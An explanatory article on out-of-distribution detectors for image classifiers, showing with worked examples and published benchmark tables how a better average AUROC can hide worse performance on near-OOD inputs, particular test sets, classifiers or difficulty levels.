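# Out-of-distribution detectors that improve on average but do worse at some difficulty levels

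## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is scored

An image classifier learns a fixed list of classes from labelled pictures and assigns every new picture to one of them, even if none fits. For example, a classifier trained on cats and dogs will label a photograph of a bicycle as a cat or a dog, often with a high predicted probability. An out-of-distribution detector computes a number for each picture and uses it to flag those that look unlike the training classes, so that the system can abstain or a person can take over.

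Researchers have published hundreds of papers on such detectors, and most comparisons use a single average score. A detector with a better average can still do worse than an older one on the images that are hardest to tell from the training classes, on the easiest images, or on those from a single source. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers.

An input is in-distribution if it belongs to one of the classes in the classifier's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. Picture quality does not affect this, so a blurred photograph of a dog is still in-distribution if dogs are one of the training classes.

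### An unknown moth

Biologists survey moths with ultraviolet camera traps and use software to name the species in each picture. More than 80 percent of insect species have not been scientifically described, so no training set covers every species the cameras will photograph. In *Open-Insect*, Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this problem. Their Central American classifier learns 636 moth species from about 72,000 pictures, and they test it on 1,724 other moth species that live in or just outside the region. They also collected 197 pictures on Barro Colorado Island in Panama that show 133 species outside the training list, dozens of them probably new to science.

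The classifier labels each of those pictures as a species it knows. If the detector flags the picture, an entomologist looks at it and may find an undescribed or invasive species. If the detector lets it through, the survey records a known moth that was not at that place on that date. The detector can also wrongly flag a known moth, which takes up the entomologist's time or removes a valid record from the survey.

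The detector computes a detector score s(x) for the picture x, which is higher for pictures that look in-distribution, and flags x as out-of-distribution if s(x) falls below a threshold t. Whoever runs the system has to choose t. Research papers mostly propose new ways to compute s.

The standard baseline for s needs nothing beyond the classifier's own output. The last layer of a classifier with K classes produces K numbers z₁, …, z_K, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

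p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The softmax response is the largest of these probabilities. Researchers often call it the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested it on images, text and speech in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. If a classifier of three species produces the numbers 5, 2 and 1 for one moth, the softmax response is 0.94. If it produces 3, 2 and 1 for another, the response is 0.67. A detector with a threshold of 0.8 accepts the first moth and flags the second.

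The softmax response is a misleading estimate of the probability that the classifier is right. The exponential function grows fast, so modest differences between the z values become large differences between the probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a classifier of handwritten digits gave pure random noise an average top probability of 91%, and gave letters in assorted typefaces 92%. Detection depends only on the ranking, however, and real digits tended to score even higher, with the softmax response ranking a digit above a letter 85% of the time.

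The softmax response is a post-hoc detector, meaning that an engineer can add it to a trained classifier without retraining. Other post-hoc detectors compute their scores differently from the same outputs, or use the classifier's internal features. The softmax baseline is surprisingly hard to beat. Chen and colleagues compared 38 methods on their moths and found that the softmax response and closely related methods still performed well.

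### AUROC and the miss rate

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the quality of the ranking. Draw one in-distribution input and one OOD input at random. AUROC is the probability that the in-distribution input gets the higher score:

AUROC = P( s(x_in) > s(x_out) )

If four known moths score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and three unknown ones score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, there are twelve pairs of one known and one unknown moth. The known moth scores higher in ten of them, so AUROC is 83%. Random scores give 50% on average, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. AUROC is the same if unknown inputs are the positive class and the sign of every score is reversed, because the same pairs are still ranked correctly.

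AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a working system uses only one. The miss rate at 95% acceptance measures performance at a single threshold t, set so that 95% of in-distribution inputs score above it. The miss rate is the share of OOD inputs that also score above t. At a miss rate of 60%, the moth survey flags one in twenty known moths and accepts six in ten unknown moths, giving them the wrong species names.

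Papers usually call this measure FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) pointed out in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that some papers count in-distribution inputs as positives and others count OOD inputs, so their FPR95 figures measure different things. If OOD inputs are the positives, FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that many later papers use, counts OOD inputs as positives.

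The choice of which rate to fix can reverse a comparison between detectors. Two of the detectors that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated, here called P and Q, have the same AUROC of 84.68%. When each catches 95% of OOD inputs, P flags 61% of in-distribution inputs and Q flags 46%, so Q looks better. When each accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, P misses 46% of OOD inputs and Q misses 80%, so P looks better.

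From here on, in-distribution inputs are the positives, and "miss rate" means the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that benchmarks often set a new threshold for each OOD test set, while a deployed detector must use one threshold chosen before anyone has seen the OOD inputs. This convention is practical because a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs depends only on those inputs, so it stays the same across OOD test sets.

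### What makes an input hard

"The detector fails on hard inputs" can mean three different things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

An OOD input may be hard because it resembles a known class. For moths, taxonomy gives a scale of resemblance. An unknown species may share a genus with a known one, share only the family, belong to a different family, or not be a moth at all. Chen and colleagues expected unknown moths from the same region to be harder than moths from Australia, and more of the local species do share a genus with a known one. *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the features of an unknown species can lie close to the boundary of one known species, which leads the classifier to make a confident mistake. Its method learns such boundaries from additional species and reaches a mean AUROC of 98.4% on the Central American part of the benchmark.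 Detection can therefore be good despite close resemblance, at least where suitable extra training data exist.

Resemblance also depends on what the classifier learned to tell apart. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, give the example of a dog breed missing from the training data. ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, lists many breeds separately, so a new breed is a fair test for a model trained on it. CIFAR-10 has ten broad classes and no breeds, so a model trained on it has learned to ignore the features that separate them. Long and colleagues argue that we should not expect a model trained on CIFAR-10 to flag a new breed.

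Difficulty can also be defined separately for each model, so that an OOD input is hard for a model that gives it a high score. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, measured difficulty this way for 525 ImageNet classifiers, sorting OOD classes into eleven severity levels for each one. Across the models, most OOD classes appeared at all eleven levels, so knowing a class's difficulty for one model doesn't help much in predicting its difficulty for another. The Viceroy butterfly was an exception, hard by both resemblance and model confidence. It looks almost exactly like the Monarch, which is an ImageNet class, and every model labelled more than half of the Viceroys as Monarchs.

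This matters for test sets built from one model's mistakes. ImageNet-O, a set of deliberately difficult OOD pictures, contains pictures chosen because ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, gave them high confidence. ResNet-50 therefore did worse on it than all the other models that Galil and colleagues tested, but this is little evidence that it is the worst detector of the 525.

In-distribution inputs also vary in difficulty. A worn or half-hidden specimen may leave the classifier undecided between two known species, which lowers the softmax response even though the right species is on the list. Hendrycks and Gimpel used this drop to find classification errors. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, the softmax response was higher for a correctly classified picture than for a misclassified one 87% of the time. A detector that relies on the softmax response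 will therefore tend to flag difficult known inputs along with unknown ones. That may suit an operator who mainly wants to avoid wrong names, but it will not suit one who is searching for new species.

### The OpenOOD v1.5 test sets

For classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues use 45,000 ImageNet images as in-distribution inputs and five other collections as OOD inputs. SSB-hard and NINCO form the near-OOD group, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O form the far-OOD group. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K. NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes, more than half of which are animal, plant or fungus species. iNaturalist contains images of plants, Textures contains images of surfaces and patterns, and OpenImage-O draws on a general photograph collection.

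On small benchmarks, "near" and "far" describe how closely a collection resembles the in-distribution images. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count other object photographs as near and digits or textures as far. The classes of ImageNet-1K are too varied to sort collections this way, so they looked at how well detectors performed on each collection and called the harder ones near-OOD. The softmax response on ResNet-50, for instance, has an AUROC of 76.02% on the near group and 85.23% on the far group. Near-OOD on ImageNet thus means "hard for the detectors that people have tried", and the same collections may not be hard for a detector built on a different principle. Each group's figure is an unweighted mean over its collections, so NINCO counts for as much as SSB-hard, which has eight times as many images.

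Some pictures in OOD test sets are not OOD. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random pictures from each of a dozen test sets and found objects from ImageNet-1K classes in 41.6% of the SSB-hard pictures, 25.6% of Textures, 4.9% of OpenImage-O and 2.5% of the iNaturalist plants. In response, they created the test set NINCO and inspected every picture in it individually.

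SSB-hard labels some pictures of known objects as OOD, so a detector that correctly accepts them gets a lower score. Only 58.4% of its OOD-labelled pictures are truly OOD. Suppose a detector ranks all of these below every in-distribution picture and scores the mislabelled pictures like any other in-distribution picture. It would rank every pair with a truly OOD picture correctly, but would get credit for only half of the pairs with a mislabelled one, for an AUROC of about 79%. A poor result on SSB-hard therefore reflects labelling errors as well as detection failures, and one should check it against NINCO before drawing strong conclusions.

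### Ahead on the mean, behind on a part

*Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tests 18 post-hoc detectors on these five collections. One of them, KNN, scores a picture by its distance to its nearest neighbours among the training pictures, in the classifier's internal features. With ResNet-50 as the classifier, KNN and the softmax response compare as follows.

| OOD test set | Group | Softmax response, AUROC (%) | KNN, AUROC (%) |
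|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | near | 72.09 | 59.47 |
| NINCO | near | 79.95 | 77.66 |
| iNaturalist | far | 88.41 | 86.70 |
| Textures | far | 82.43 | 97.53 |
| OpenImage-O | far | 84.86 | 86.67 |
| Mean of the five | | 81.55 | 81.61 |

KNN's mean score is 0.06 of a point higher than the softmax response's, which is a tie for any practical purpose, but the two differ widely within each group. KNN scores lower on near-OOD (68.56% to 76.02%) and higher on far-OOD (90.30% to 85.23%). Within the far group, KNN still scores lower on iNaturalist, and its lead there comes almost entirely from Textures. The size of the near-OOD gap is uncertain, since it is 12.6 points on the contaminated SSB-hard and only 2.3 on the clean NINCO. The direction of the gap seems reliable, because Zhang and colleagues ran KNN on the same architecture and also found that it scored below the softmax response on near-OOD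 (71.10%) and above it on far-OOD (90.18%).

Galil and colleagues warned of this problem in general terms: whoever picks a detector by its performance on all the data may end up with a poor one for the difficulty level that the task presents. The question can be put more exactly. Write M(A) for the result of detector A on the whole test, with higher values better, and M_G(A) for its result on a subset G of the inputs. The case of interest is a newer detector B for which

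M(B) > M(A) but M_G(B) < M_G(A).

The subset G may be a difficulty level, a class, an image source or the group of people whom the inputs concern. It may also consist of in-distribution inputs, as when a new detector catches more unknown moths overall but starts rejecting one known species. It must be possible to tell which inputs belong to G without first looking at which ones B got wrong. Otherwise the question is meaningless, because almost any two detectors that rank inputs differently will each do worse than the other on some inputs, and a critic could always define a group from B's mistakes.

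## How an average can rise while one difficulty level gets worse

AUROC over several groups of OOD inputs is a weighted mean of each group's AUROC, so a large enough gain on one group outweighs a loss on another. The weights depend on how the benchmark was assembled, and a different but equally reasonable set of weights can change which detector ranks first.

### AUROC on a mixture of OOD groups

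Suppose the OOD inputs fall into m groups, and let w_g be the share that belongs to group g, so that the shares add up to 1. Drawing an OOD input at random is the same as drawing a group with probability w_g and then drawing an input from that group. If every group faces the same in-distribution inputs, the law of total probability gives

AUROC = w₁ · AUROC₁ + … + w_m · AUROC_m

where AUROC_g is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random input from group g. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, state this identity for scores that rank people by risk.

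In the earlier example, four known moths had scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and three unknown ones had scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. Suppose the unknown moth at 0.7 shares a genus with a known species and the other two do not. Only two of the four known moths score above 0.7, so AUROC is 50% on the close relative. It is 100% on the other two, which score below all the known moths. One third of 50% plus two thirds of 100% is 83%, the same figure we got by counting all twelve pairs.

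For an old detector A and a new detector B, tested on the same inputs, subtracting one mean from the other gives

AUROC(B) − AUROC(A) = w₁ · Δ₁ + … + w_m · Δ_m

where Δ_g is B's gain on group g, negative if B does worse there. The overall change is positive whenever the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses, however large a single loss may be.

The identity holds only when all groups share the same in-distribution inputs. Otherwise, the total AUROC also depends on pairs that cross from one group to another, which the groups' separate AUROCs leave out. Kallus and Zhou show how much those pairs can matter, using a risk score trained on COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants. A good score ranks people who did not reoffend above people who went on to commit a violent offence. Within each race, the score ranked such pairs correctly about equally often, 73.7% of the time for Black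 defendants and 70.1% for white defendants. Across races, it ranked Black defendants who did not reoffend above white defendants who did in only 60.4% of pairs, compared with 81.3% for white defendants who did not reoffend and Black defendants who did. A moth survey that computes one AUROC per camera site could miss a similar gap, because it never compares known moths at one site with unknown moths at another.

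### The miss rate on a mixture

The overall miss rate at 95% acceptance is also the weighted mean of the OOD groups' miss rates, because the threshold does not depend on the OOD mixture.

Changing the in-distribution mixture moves the threshold, and then the rule fails. Suppose that clear specimens of known moths have scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, while worn specimens and unknown moths both have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. With clear specimens only, a threshold of 0.525 accepts 95% of them and misses 47.5% of the unknown moths. With worn specimens only, the threshold drops to 0.05 and the miss rate is 95%. With equal numbers of each, the threshold is 0.10 and the miss rate is 90%, well above the midpoint of about 71%, because the lowest-scoring 5% of the mixture consists entirely of worn specimens. The mixture's AUROC is 62.5%, which is midway between 75% for clear specimens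 and 50% for worn ones.

The opposite convention for FPR95 sets a separate threshold for each OOD test set, so the mean of five FPR95 values does not describe how a detector would perform at any single threshold.

### The share at which the order flips

KNN, the nearest-neighbour detector, tied with the softmax response on the mean of five test sets and lost on the near group. ViM makes a useful third case. It combines the classifier's outputs with a measure of how far a picture's internal features stray from the directions that training pictures mostly use. Shin and Kim report these AUROCs for ResNet-50:

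| Detector | Near-OOD (2 sets) | Far-OOD (3 sets) | Mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 76.02 | 85.23 | 81.55 |
| KNN | 68.56 | 90.30 | 81.61 |
| ViM | 72.04 | 92.61 | 84.38 |

Suppose a new detector loses L points on near-OOD and gains G points on far-OOD. If near-OOD inputs make up a share w of the mixture, the overall change is (1 − w) · G − w · L. It reaches zero at the break-even share

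w* = G / (G + L)

Compared with the softmax response, KNN loses 7.46 points on near-OOD inputs and gains 5.07 on far-OOD inputs, so its average is higher only when near-OOD inputs make up less than 5.07 / 12.53, or about 40.5%, of the total. Two of the benchmark's five test sets are near-OOD, a share of 40%, so KNN comes out ahead by only 0.06 of a point. ViM loses 3.98 points and gains 7.38, so it stays ahead of the softmax response until the near-OOD share reaches about 65%. ViM also does better than KNN on each of the five test sets, so its average is higher than KNN's at any near-OOD share.

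The break-even share varies more than the scores used to calculate it. With the KNN scores from Zhang and colleagues, KNN's break-even share moves from 40.5% to about 50%. ViM's hardly changes, because their scores for it, 72.08% and 92.68%, are close to Shin and Kim's. Each comparison should take its near-OOD and far-OOD scores from the same set of results, because scores from different papers come from different experiments.

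### Weighting by test set, by group or by image

Weighting every test set equally is a convention. One could instead weight the near and far groups equally, or pool all the pictures so that each counts once.

Pooling requires the number of pictures in each set. SSB-hard has 49,000 and NINCO has 5,879. For the far sets, Bitterwolf and colleagues give 10,000 for iNaturalist and 5,640 for Textures. *ViM* (2022), the paper that proposed the detector, also introduced OpenImage-O, which has 17,632 pictures. Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,763 of those for tuning, which leaves 15,869. Some researchers leave out four of the 47 patterns in Textures, but that would change the pooled means by less than 0.2 points.

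Applying the three weightings to Shin and Kim's scores gives three different orders:

| Weighting | Near-OOD share | Softmax response | KNN | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each test set equally | 40% | 81.55 | 81.61 | 84.38 |
| Each group equally | 50% | 80.63 | 79.43 | 82.33 |
| Each image equally | 64% | 77.53 | 71.34 | 75.85 |

In the last row, ViM's average falls even though the near group's share, 64%, is below ViM's break-even share of 65%. A break-even share is only valid while the composition of each group stays fixed, and the 65% figure assumes that SSB-hard and NINCO count equally within the near group. When every image counts once, SSB-hard makes up 89% of the near group, and ViM's loss on that group grows from 4.0 to 6.1 points. Textures, where ViM does best, shrinks to 18% of the far group, and ViM's gain on that group falls from 7.4 to 5.9 points. These changes lower the break-even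 share to about 49%.

Pooling by image also puts 57% of the total weight on SSB-hard, where about four in ten pictures show a known class. Pictures of known classes tend to hide differences between detectors. Bitterwolf and colleagues found this with a vision transformer, a classifier with a different design from ResNet-50. They removed the pictures of known objects from Species, a collection of wildlife photographs. The miss rate then fell by 25.6% for the softmax response and by 33.2% for a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a picture's features lie from the average features of each class.

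None of these weightings is correct in general. Weighting by image count depends on how many photographs somebody collected, and weighting by test set depends on how many test sets the benchmark's designers chose. For a deployed detector, the relevant weight for each kind of OOD input is its share of the OOD inputs the detector will receive, before adjusting for how harmful each error is. An operator rarely knows those shares exactly, but often knows enough to say whether they are above or below 40% or 65%.

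### How easy test sets shape the mean

KNN's 0.06-point average lead over the softmax response depends on one test set, Textures. KNN gains 15.10 points there, which adds 3.02 points to the mean of the five sets, while its changes on the other four together subtract 2.96. Without Textures, KNN trails by an average of 3.7 points. ViM leads by 2.8 points across all five sets but trails by 0.3 points without Textures.

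Textures is also a poor set to base a decision on, because about a quarter of its pictures show ImageNet objects. For example, the "striped" pictures often show zebras. The weighted-mean identity implies that even if ViM ranked every truly OOD picture perfectly, it could reach 97.95% only by ranking the pictures of known objects below in-distribution ones in about nine pairs out of ten. ViM therefore gives low scores to many pictures that a good detector would accept, and this raises its benchmark result.

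ODIN, a detector that changes the input slightly and flattens the class probabilities before taking the largest, shows a similar pattern on CIFAR-100. In *RankOOD* (2025), its mean score over six OOD test sets is 0.9 points higher than that of the softmax response. ODIN gains 7.7 points on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but loses 3.9 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and 0.3 and 0.4 on the two near-OOD sets. Without MNIST, its mean would be half a point lower than the softmax response's. The benchmark counts both digit sets as far-OOD, so the far-OOD average rises even though ODIN does worse on SVHN. The far sets are also not the easier ones here, since the softmax response averages 77.76% on them and 80.27% on the near sets.

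A test set affects the ranking of detectors more when it has more weight in the average and when the detectors' scores on it differ more. The softmax response scores 82.43% on Textures, which leaves a new detector more than 17 points to gain. A saturated set, where both detectors already score close to 100%, rarely changes which one ranks first, but it shrinks the difference between their averages. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) uses eight OOD test sets, of which only SSB-hard and NINCO are near-OOD. With equal weights, a five-point loss on both near-OOD sets lowers the mean by only 1.25 points if the other six scores stay the same. An average gain of 1.7 points on those six would raise the mean despite the loss.

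Detectors do not always score near the maximum on pictures that look easy to a person. Besides the five usual sets, Krumpl and colleagues include handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing, and synthetic images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor. Their classifiers' scores, averaged over detectors, varied more on these additions than on near-OOD, so the additions can have a large effect on an overall ranking. Bitterwolf and colleagues, who made the synthetic images, found that many detectors did poorly on them, particularly some that did well on natural photographs. A detector can therefore have the highest average and still fail on inputs that a person would reject at a glance.

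The average can also hide an improvement on hard inputs. Shin and Kim add a signal called PLUS to existing detectors to catch more near-OOD inputs. On a vision transformer, they combined it with MDS++, a version of the Mahalanobis detector that first rescales every picture's features to the same length. Near-OOD AUROC rose from 79.87% to 81.09%, and far-OOD AUROC fell from 93.29% to 92.26%. Because three of the five sets are far-OOD, the mean over all five fell from 87.92% to 87.79%. Someone choosing by the mean would reject PLUS here, even if they cared mainly about near-OOD inputs.

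### Averages over several classifiers

Papers often average over classifiers as well as test sets, which can hide losses in the same way. Across the seven ImageNet classifiers in Shin and Kim's results, MDS++ beats the softmax response on near-OOD by an average of about 2.0 points. The gain comes from four newer designs: 6.4 points on ViT-B/16, 5.0 on MaxViT-T, 3.2 on ConvNeXt-B and 2.2 on Swin-T. MDS++ is worse on all three ResNets, by 1.5 points on ResNet-18, 1.3 on ResNet-50 and 0.3 on a wider version of ResNet-50. A benchmark with five ResNets and two transformers could have shown an average loss.

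This average over classifiers is harder to justify than one over OOD groups. A deployed system may well receive a mixture of near-OOD and far-OOD inputs, and a weighted mean then describes its performance on that mixture. But the system normally runs only one classifier, so a team that uses ResNet-50 gets the 1.3-point loss and doesn't benefit from the gain on ViT-B/16.

Matching the architecture is not enough either. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods. They used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among its possible sources. The type of OOD input (near, far, extreme or synthetic) accounted for 34% of the variation. The interaction between classifier and detector accounted for another 21%, meaning that a detector's advantage depended on how the classifier had been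 trained. Neither the choice of classifier nor the choice of detector alone accounted for nearly as much as their interaction. Without the near-OOD sets, where all the detectors struggled, the interaction's share rose to 33%.

The rankings show that the order of the detectors changed between classifiers, which an interaction alone does not imply. SCALE had the best average rank, but that was 5.15 out of 21, so several other detectors often beat it, and which ones did depended on the classifier. SCALE and several other strong detectors performed at or near their best on the standard ResNet-50, the model researchers usually use to develop and test new detectors. A published lead on that model may therefore overstate the lead a team will get with a differently trained classifier.

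The amount of training data can matter just as much. In *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues trained ResNet-34 classifiers and compared detectors on 16 pairs of in-distribution and OOD datasets. The Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs with all the training data, but on only 3 with a tenth of it. With the full data, ODIN beat the softmax response, an older baseline, on 14 pairs and did worse on the other two.

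## Detection measured at eleven difficulty levels on ImageNet

The labels "near" and "far" split OOD inputs into only two groups, and a detector can do well on most of the near group while failing on the hardest part of it. Galil and colleagues instead tested 525 ImageNet classifiers at eleven severity levels. They found that replacing the softmax response with another score can improve detection at some levels and worsen it at others.

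### Building the levels

The OOD classes come from ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that includes the 1,000 training classes. Galil and colleagues first removed the classes that overlap with a training class: the training classes themselves, broader and narrower versions of them ("bear", because "brown bear" is a training class), objects that usually appear in the same picture as one ("pool table", because of "pool ball"), and duplicates such as a second class called "hen". They kept animals that only look like a training class, such as the Viceroy butterfly. Users of their code can remove these and man-made lookalikes, such as cue balls and ping-pong balls, if their task does not require telling them apart from the training classes.

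The algorithm then builds a separate set of levels for each pair of a classifier and a detector score s:

1. Draw 200 random pictures of each OOD class, leaving out classes that have fewer. Set aside 150 to estimate difficulty and 50 for the test.
2. Average s over the 150 pictures. A high average means that the class looks in-distribution and is hard to detect.
3. Sort the classes by this average, lowest first.
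4. Slide a window of 1,000 classes along the sorted list, one class at a time, so that each position gives a group of similar difficulty.
5. Take the groups at the 0th, 10th, 20th and so on up to the 100th percentile of positions. These are levels 0 to 10.
6. Compute the AUROC at each level, with the 50 test pictures per class as OOD inputs and ImageNet's validation pictures, also 50 per class, as in-distribution inputs.

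Using separate pictures for sorting and testing keeps level 10 from looking harder than it is, because some classes get a high average partly by luck.

The levels do not necessarily cover every class. An earlier draft of the study, *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2022), had 12,563 classes left after filtering, which gives 11,564 window positions. Neighbouring levels start about 1,156 positions apart but hold only 1,000 classes each, so about 156 classes fall between each pair, and about an eighth of all classes belong to no level. The published version removes more classes at the start, so its gaps are smaller or gone.

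Every classifier's AUROC fell as severity rose, and at level 10 it was close to chance. Some decline is inevitable, because the algorithm sorts the classes by the same score it then tests. ViT-L/32-384, a large vision transformer, had the highest AUROC at every level.

Mislabelled pictures probably explain part of the poor result at level 10. Galil and colleagues filtered whole classes but did not inspect individual pictures. Many pictures in SSB-hard, which also comes from ImageNet-21k, show known objects. Classifiers tend to be confident about such pictures, so OOD classes that contain many of them tend to end up at level 10.

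### Other scores in place of the softmax response

Galil and colleagues compared the softmax response with four alternatives. One of them, ODIN, improved detection for most classifiers but worsened it for others. For ViT-L/32-384, it raised AUROC by 0.4% at severity level 0 and by 9% at level 10. For some other classifiers, it helped less or became harmful as severity rose.

Galil and colleagues plot the classifiers whose detection got worse with ODIN in a chart but give no numbers for them in the text. The study therefore shows that ODIN can make detection worse at particular levels, but not how often a classifier improved on average and got worse at one level. The chart shows relative changes. If the percentages in the text are also relative, a 9% gain on an AUROC of 60% would be 5.4 percentage points. Galil and colleagues used the ODIN settings that gave the best mean over all levels on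 seven classifiers, and they suggest that a particular level may need its own settings.

Entropy measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. As a detector score, it gave a positive median gain over the softmax response at every level except 7, 8 and 9. These exceptions are in a figure caption, and the main text includes only the general statement that entropy helps in most cases. A benchmark with only levels 0, 5 and 10 would have shown a median gain at every level.

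Monte Carlo dropout runs the classifier 30 times with random parts of the network switched off, averages the probabilities and takes the entropy of the result. It improved detection mainly at low difficulty levels. MobileNets, which are small networks for phones, followed this pattern, but vision transformers gained more at high levels. Entropy from a single run without dropout did almost as well, so most of the gain does not come from dropout.

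In their draft, Galil and colleagues also tested how well dropout separated correct classifications from errors on in-distribution inputs, using eleven networks from the MobileNet and VGG families. Its AUROC was lower than the softmax response's on all eleven, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. A moth survey that adopted dropout to find unknown species could therefore get worse at detecting when it has misidentified a known species.

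The fourth alternative uses the largest raw logit, the classifier's highest output before softmax. It made most classifiers worse at detection but improved a few greatly. ViT-L/32-384 gained 10.6%, and its pairing with this score was the best combination of classifier and score in the study. A researcher who tested only one classifier would therefore have recommended or rejected raw logits depending on which classifier they chose.

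### CLIP and the hardest classes

CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with text, is the clearest case of a detector with a high average but a weak result on hard inputs. Galil and colleagues used it as a detector by encoding the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and scoring each picture by its similarity to the closest name. This method needs no training on ImageNet pictures.

The best CLIP model had a higher mean AUROC over the eleven levels than 96% of the other models, but at level 10 it was below the median. Since at least half of the models did better than CLIP at level 10 and only 4% had a mean as high as CLIP's, at least 46% of the models, or about 240, had a lower mean than CLIP but did better on their hardest classes.

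A comparison of three ResNet-50 networks showed the same pattern: one with standard ImageNet training, one also trained on unlabelled images, and a CLIP model. The CLIP model was ahead up to level 6, by a wide margin at the lowest levels, and behind from level 7 on.

Galil and colleagues suspect that class names cause the problem. "Viceroy butterfly" and "monarch butterfly" share a word, so CLIP may match a picture of any butterfly more closely to the text for the monarch. An ordinary classifier confuses two butterflies only if they look alike. This hypothesis would explain why CLIP does well on unrelated objects and poorly on close relatives.

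Later detectors built on CLIP have improved on hard inputs, but not always on easy ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC gain of 5.5% on near-OOD sets over earlier detectors that need no ImageNet training, and 0.77% on an older benchmark of four test sets. *ClusterMine* (2025) compares MCM, which uses only the names of the known classes, with NegLabel, which adds words for things outside those classes. NegLabel scores higher on the near-OOD set SSB (82.80% against 79.69%) but lower on Textures (83.13% against 90.40%).

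The detector that *ClusterMine* proposes beats MCM on four of five test sets but loses by 0.9 points on Places. About 60% of Places overlaps in meaning with the ImageNet classes, so a detector can lose points there for correctly accepting pictures as in-distribution.

### What a loss at one level implies

Level 10 for ODIN and level 10 for the softmax response contain different classes, because the algorithm sorts the classes again for every score. A level is therefore not a subgroup G, which is a fixed set of inputs on which two detectors are compared. If one detector does worse than another at some level, it still must do worse on some class, as long as the levels sort the classes correctly by difficulty.

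If a new detector B has a lower AUROC than an old detector A at some difficulty level, B must do worse than A on at least one OOD class. Suppose instead that B does at least as well as A on every class. When each detector's class AUROCs are sorted from lowest to highest, B's value at each rank is then at least as high as A's. Each class contributes 50 pictures, so a level's AUROC is the mean over its 1,000 classes, and B cannot be lower than A at any level.

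Galil and colleagues give a related argument for comparing two classifiers at level 10. If classifier A does better on its own hardest classes than B does on B's, then A also does better than B on B's hardest classes, because those can't be harder for A than A's own. The models that beat CLIP at level 10 should therefore also beat it on the 1,000 classes that are hardest for CLIP, so CLIP's weak result at level 10 does not come from an unlucky selection of classes.

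Both arguments assume that the classes are in order of AUROC, but the algorithm sorts them by average score, and the two orders can differ. Suppose all in-distribution pictures score between 0.91 and 0.99. One OOD class scores 0.9 on every picture, and another scores 1.0 on half of its pictures and 0.6 on the rest. The algorithm ranks the first class as harder because its average is 0.9 and the second's is 0.8, even though the first has an AUROC of 100% and the second only 50%. A small loss at one level may therefore come from the sorting, but a large one is good evidence that some classes got worse.

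The reverse inference fails even with perfect sorting. Suppose there are only two unknown moth species, and each forms its own level:

| Detector | AUROC on species X | AUROC on species Y | Hardest level | Easiest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| B | 92% | 62% | 62% | 92% |

Detector B is two points better at both levels and 28 points worse on species Y. The levels show how much difficulty each detector has, but not whether the same species are difficult for each. Each level also contains 1,000 classes, so gains on some can hide losses on others, as in an average over test sets.

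Testing every score on the levels built for the softmax response would avoid this, but Galil and colleagues decided against it because it might give the other scores an unfair advantage. Level 10 would consist of the classes on which the softmax response does worst, so a score that made different mistakes would look better even if it made just as many. ImageNet-O has the same bias against ResNet-50.

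A fairer comparison would test both scores on both sets of levels. If the new score does worse even on the classes that are hardest for the old one, the result is convincing, because choosing those classes puts the old score at a disadvantage. If it does worse only on its own hardest classes, the way the classes were chosen may explain the loss. Listing each class's AUROC under both scores would show the losses directly, though each figure would be quite noisy with 50 pictures per class.

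### Rankings of classifiers across levels

Galil and colleagues also found a result that seems to make separate levels less important. With the softmax response as the score throughout, they ranked all the classifiers at each level and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings. It is 1 if two levels put the classifiers in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Three rows of their results are enough to show the pattern:

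| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Level 5 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| Level 10 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

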